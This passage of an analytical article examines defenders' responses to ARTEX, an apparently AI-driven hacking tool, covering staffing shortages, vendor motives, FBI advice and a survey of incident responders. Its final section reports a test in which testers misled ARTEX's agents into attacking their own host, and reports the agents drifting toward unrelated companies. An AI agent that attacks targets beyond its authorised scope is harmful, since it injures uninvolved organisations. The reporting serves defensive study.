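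If Strand is right about pay, hiring will be hardest for the organizations Thomas and Eichenbaum are worried about. A rural hospital can't outbid a bank for an experienced analyst. It might be able to hire a graduate, but the people who could train that person are already busy. Sabin (2026), in *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines*, described defenders at the end of October as "pummeled with attacks, vulnerabilities and false alarms".

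Katmor has the better argument about speed, because adding another analyst doesn't shorten the response much if that analyst is asleep when the attack starts. But automation also needs people to find out which programs use a machine account before software can safely suspend it, and to reconnect laptops that the software isolates by mistake. If a hospital buys automatic containment but has nobody to configure it, the system may do nothing or may disconnect the pharmacy.

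Katmor wants the government to widen access to real-time threat information and to fund defensive automation, especially for critical infrastructure with few resources. He also wants practical standards for seeing which identities exist, limiting their permissions and containing attacks automatically. Orchid sells software for discovering and managing identities, so a standard requiring continuous "identity visibility" would directly help its business.

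Three days after the interviews, the FBI issued its notice, which recommended automatic containment and narrow, short-lived credentials for machine accounts. These recommendations match parts of Katmor's list, but they are only advice and don't provide funding or set standards. CISA can impose requirements on federal civilian agencies, such as its deadlines for fixing software flaws. It can't do the same for most private companies, so general standards would probably have to come from Congress or the regulators of individual industries.

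Organizations can remove delays caused by their own rules without hiring anyone or buying software. In Todd's article on the November alert, Collin Hogue-Spears of Black Duck suggests checking whether a company's change board, the committee that approves changes to its systems, would take longer to disable a compromised application than the attackers need. Morey Haber of BeyondTrust similarly warns that an attack lasting a few hours "will not wait for a ticket queue".

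### Basic discipline or new products?

Darren Guccione, chief executive of Keeper Security, objects to companies that sell AI tools as the only answer to AI-driven attacks. He told Zurier that organizations can't add defensive AI to "a broken foundation" and expect it to work. He said they should first limit permissions, protect passwords embedded in code, require phishing-resistant logins and remove standing administrator rights.

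Guccione's list is sensible, but Keeper sells password management and privileged account controls that cover much of it, so his criticism of other companies' products also promotes his own. He goes too far in saying that locking down privileged access would "neutralize" the attackers' advantage in scale and speed. Narrow permissions limit what an agent gains after breaking in, but they don't stop it from trying two hundred other companies the same night.

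Todd's headline, *AI Attacks Are Logging in, Not Breaking In*, also emphasizes identity, and Haber describes ARTEX as using "keys it finds lying around". The headline fits the ConnectWise case but not most of the entry methods listed in the FBI's November alert. Todd's 17 November article also repeats the early, overstated claim about access to ConnectWise customers' tenants.

Hogue-Spears also points out that Microsoft's identity service records sign-ins by applications separately from sign-ins by people, a detail that general advice about identity tends to omit. A team that watches only employees' logins could therefore miss an attack like the one through ConnectWise. He recommends an alert whenever a supplier's application signs in from outside the supplier's usual systems.

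Security company employees and a digital-rights nonprofit share CISA's view that the weaknesses are familiar. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike and Guillaume Valadon of GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked credentials, both say so in ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026). Ladkani (2026) reaches the same conclusion in *ARTEX Didn’t Invent New Attacks. It Ended Our Grace Period*, written for SMEX, a nonprofit whose readers include journalists and activists. SMEX has no security product to sell, so its agreement is a useful check on the companies' motives. However, its article is a response to the FBI's alert, not a separate investigation of the attacks.

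The FBI recommends both basic security measures and automation, so the dispute over them is smaller than it sounds. Which comes first matters most to an organization with a limited budget. The furniture wholesaler would get more from switching off its old portal, which costs almost nothing, than from buying an AI system to monitor it.

### What incident responders reported

Incident responders, the specialists companies call after a break-in, see firsthand how busy attackers are. Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026) carries a Reuters survey of 16 security, technology and insurance companies about October, which some in the industry call "Black October". Most of the companies reported large increases, but they counted different things.

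| Company | Reported change in October | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| GuidePoint Security | Fivefold | Calls from regular customers for response teams |
| Sygnia | Threefold | Attacks, compared with October 2025 |
| Cisco | More than double | Incidents, compared with its 2026 average |
| Kroll | Up 72% | Incident response work, compared with a year earlier |
| Rapid7 | Up 41% | Incidents, compared with October 2025 |
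| Booz Allen Hamilton | Up 27% | Incident response work, compared with a year earlier |
| Sophos and Huntress | No change | Incidents, compared with October 2025 |

An average of these figures would mean little. Calls can rise faster than break-ins because customers who have read about AI attacks may ask for help with problems they would once have ignored. The companies also sell the help they describe as scarce. But Sygnia's chief executive, Guy Segal, said the company turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had from January to June. Refusing paying customers is better evidence of a shortage than a general statement that demand is high.

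Christiaan Beek, a vice president at Rapid7, was more skeptical that AI-assisted hackers were overwhelming defenders. He said that minor intrusions were rising quickly, but the number of severe ones his company handled had stayed level. At Sophos, the number of incidents didn't change, but billable hours rose 23%, so the average case took more work.

The survey doesn't count AI-driven breaches separately, so it supports the practitioners' concern about capacity better than the claim that AI caused the whole increase. Jones (2026), in *FBI rolls out Countershift program in response to surge in AI-enabled attacks*, makes the stronger claim that attacks are moving too fast for most security teams to block. The survey can't confirm that, because incident responders mainly see the attacks that succeeded. Given the shortage of responders, organizations can arrange emergency help in advance, since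 everyone may be fully booked when an attack happens.

### A skeptical test of ARTEX

Kevin Joensen of Baldur Security, a Danish penetration-testing company, thought the alarm about ARTEX had obscured how fragile the software is. *ARTEX, go hack yourself* (Joensen, 2026) describes a test in which the company ran its own copy of ARTEX against its own website. The testers misled the agents into attacking the machine running ARTEX, which wasted the money the operator was spending on AI models. The testers eventually took control of that machine.

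Joensen also found that ARTEX quickly started considering unrelated companies that resembled the target. That makes the tool risky for a legitimate tester, who has permission to attack only one organization, though a criminal has less reason to care. Agents might also attack a company by mistake because its name or web address resembles the target's.

The test used one model and a target that had prepared for the attack, so it doesn't show how often ordinary defenders could fool ARTEX. Most organizations shouldn't try to take over an attacker's server, because doing so is illegal in many countries and the server may belong to another victim. Vapor Panda's break-ins show that fragile software can still do a lot of damage, because an operator can start again the next morning after agents spend a night attacking themselves.
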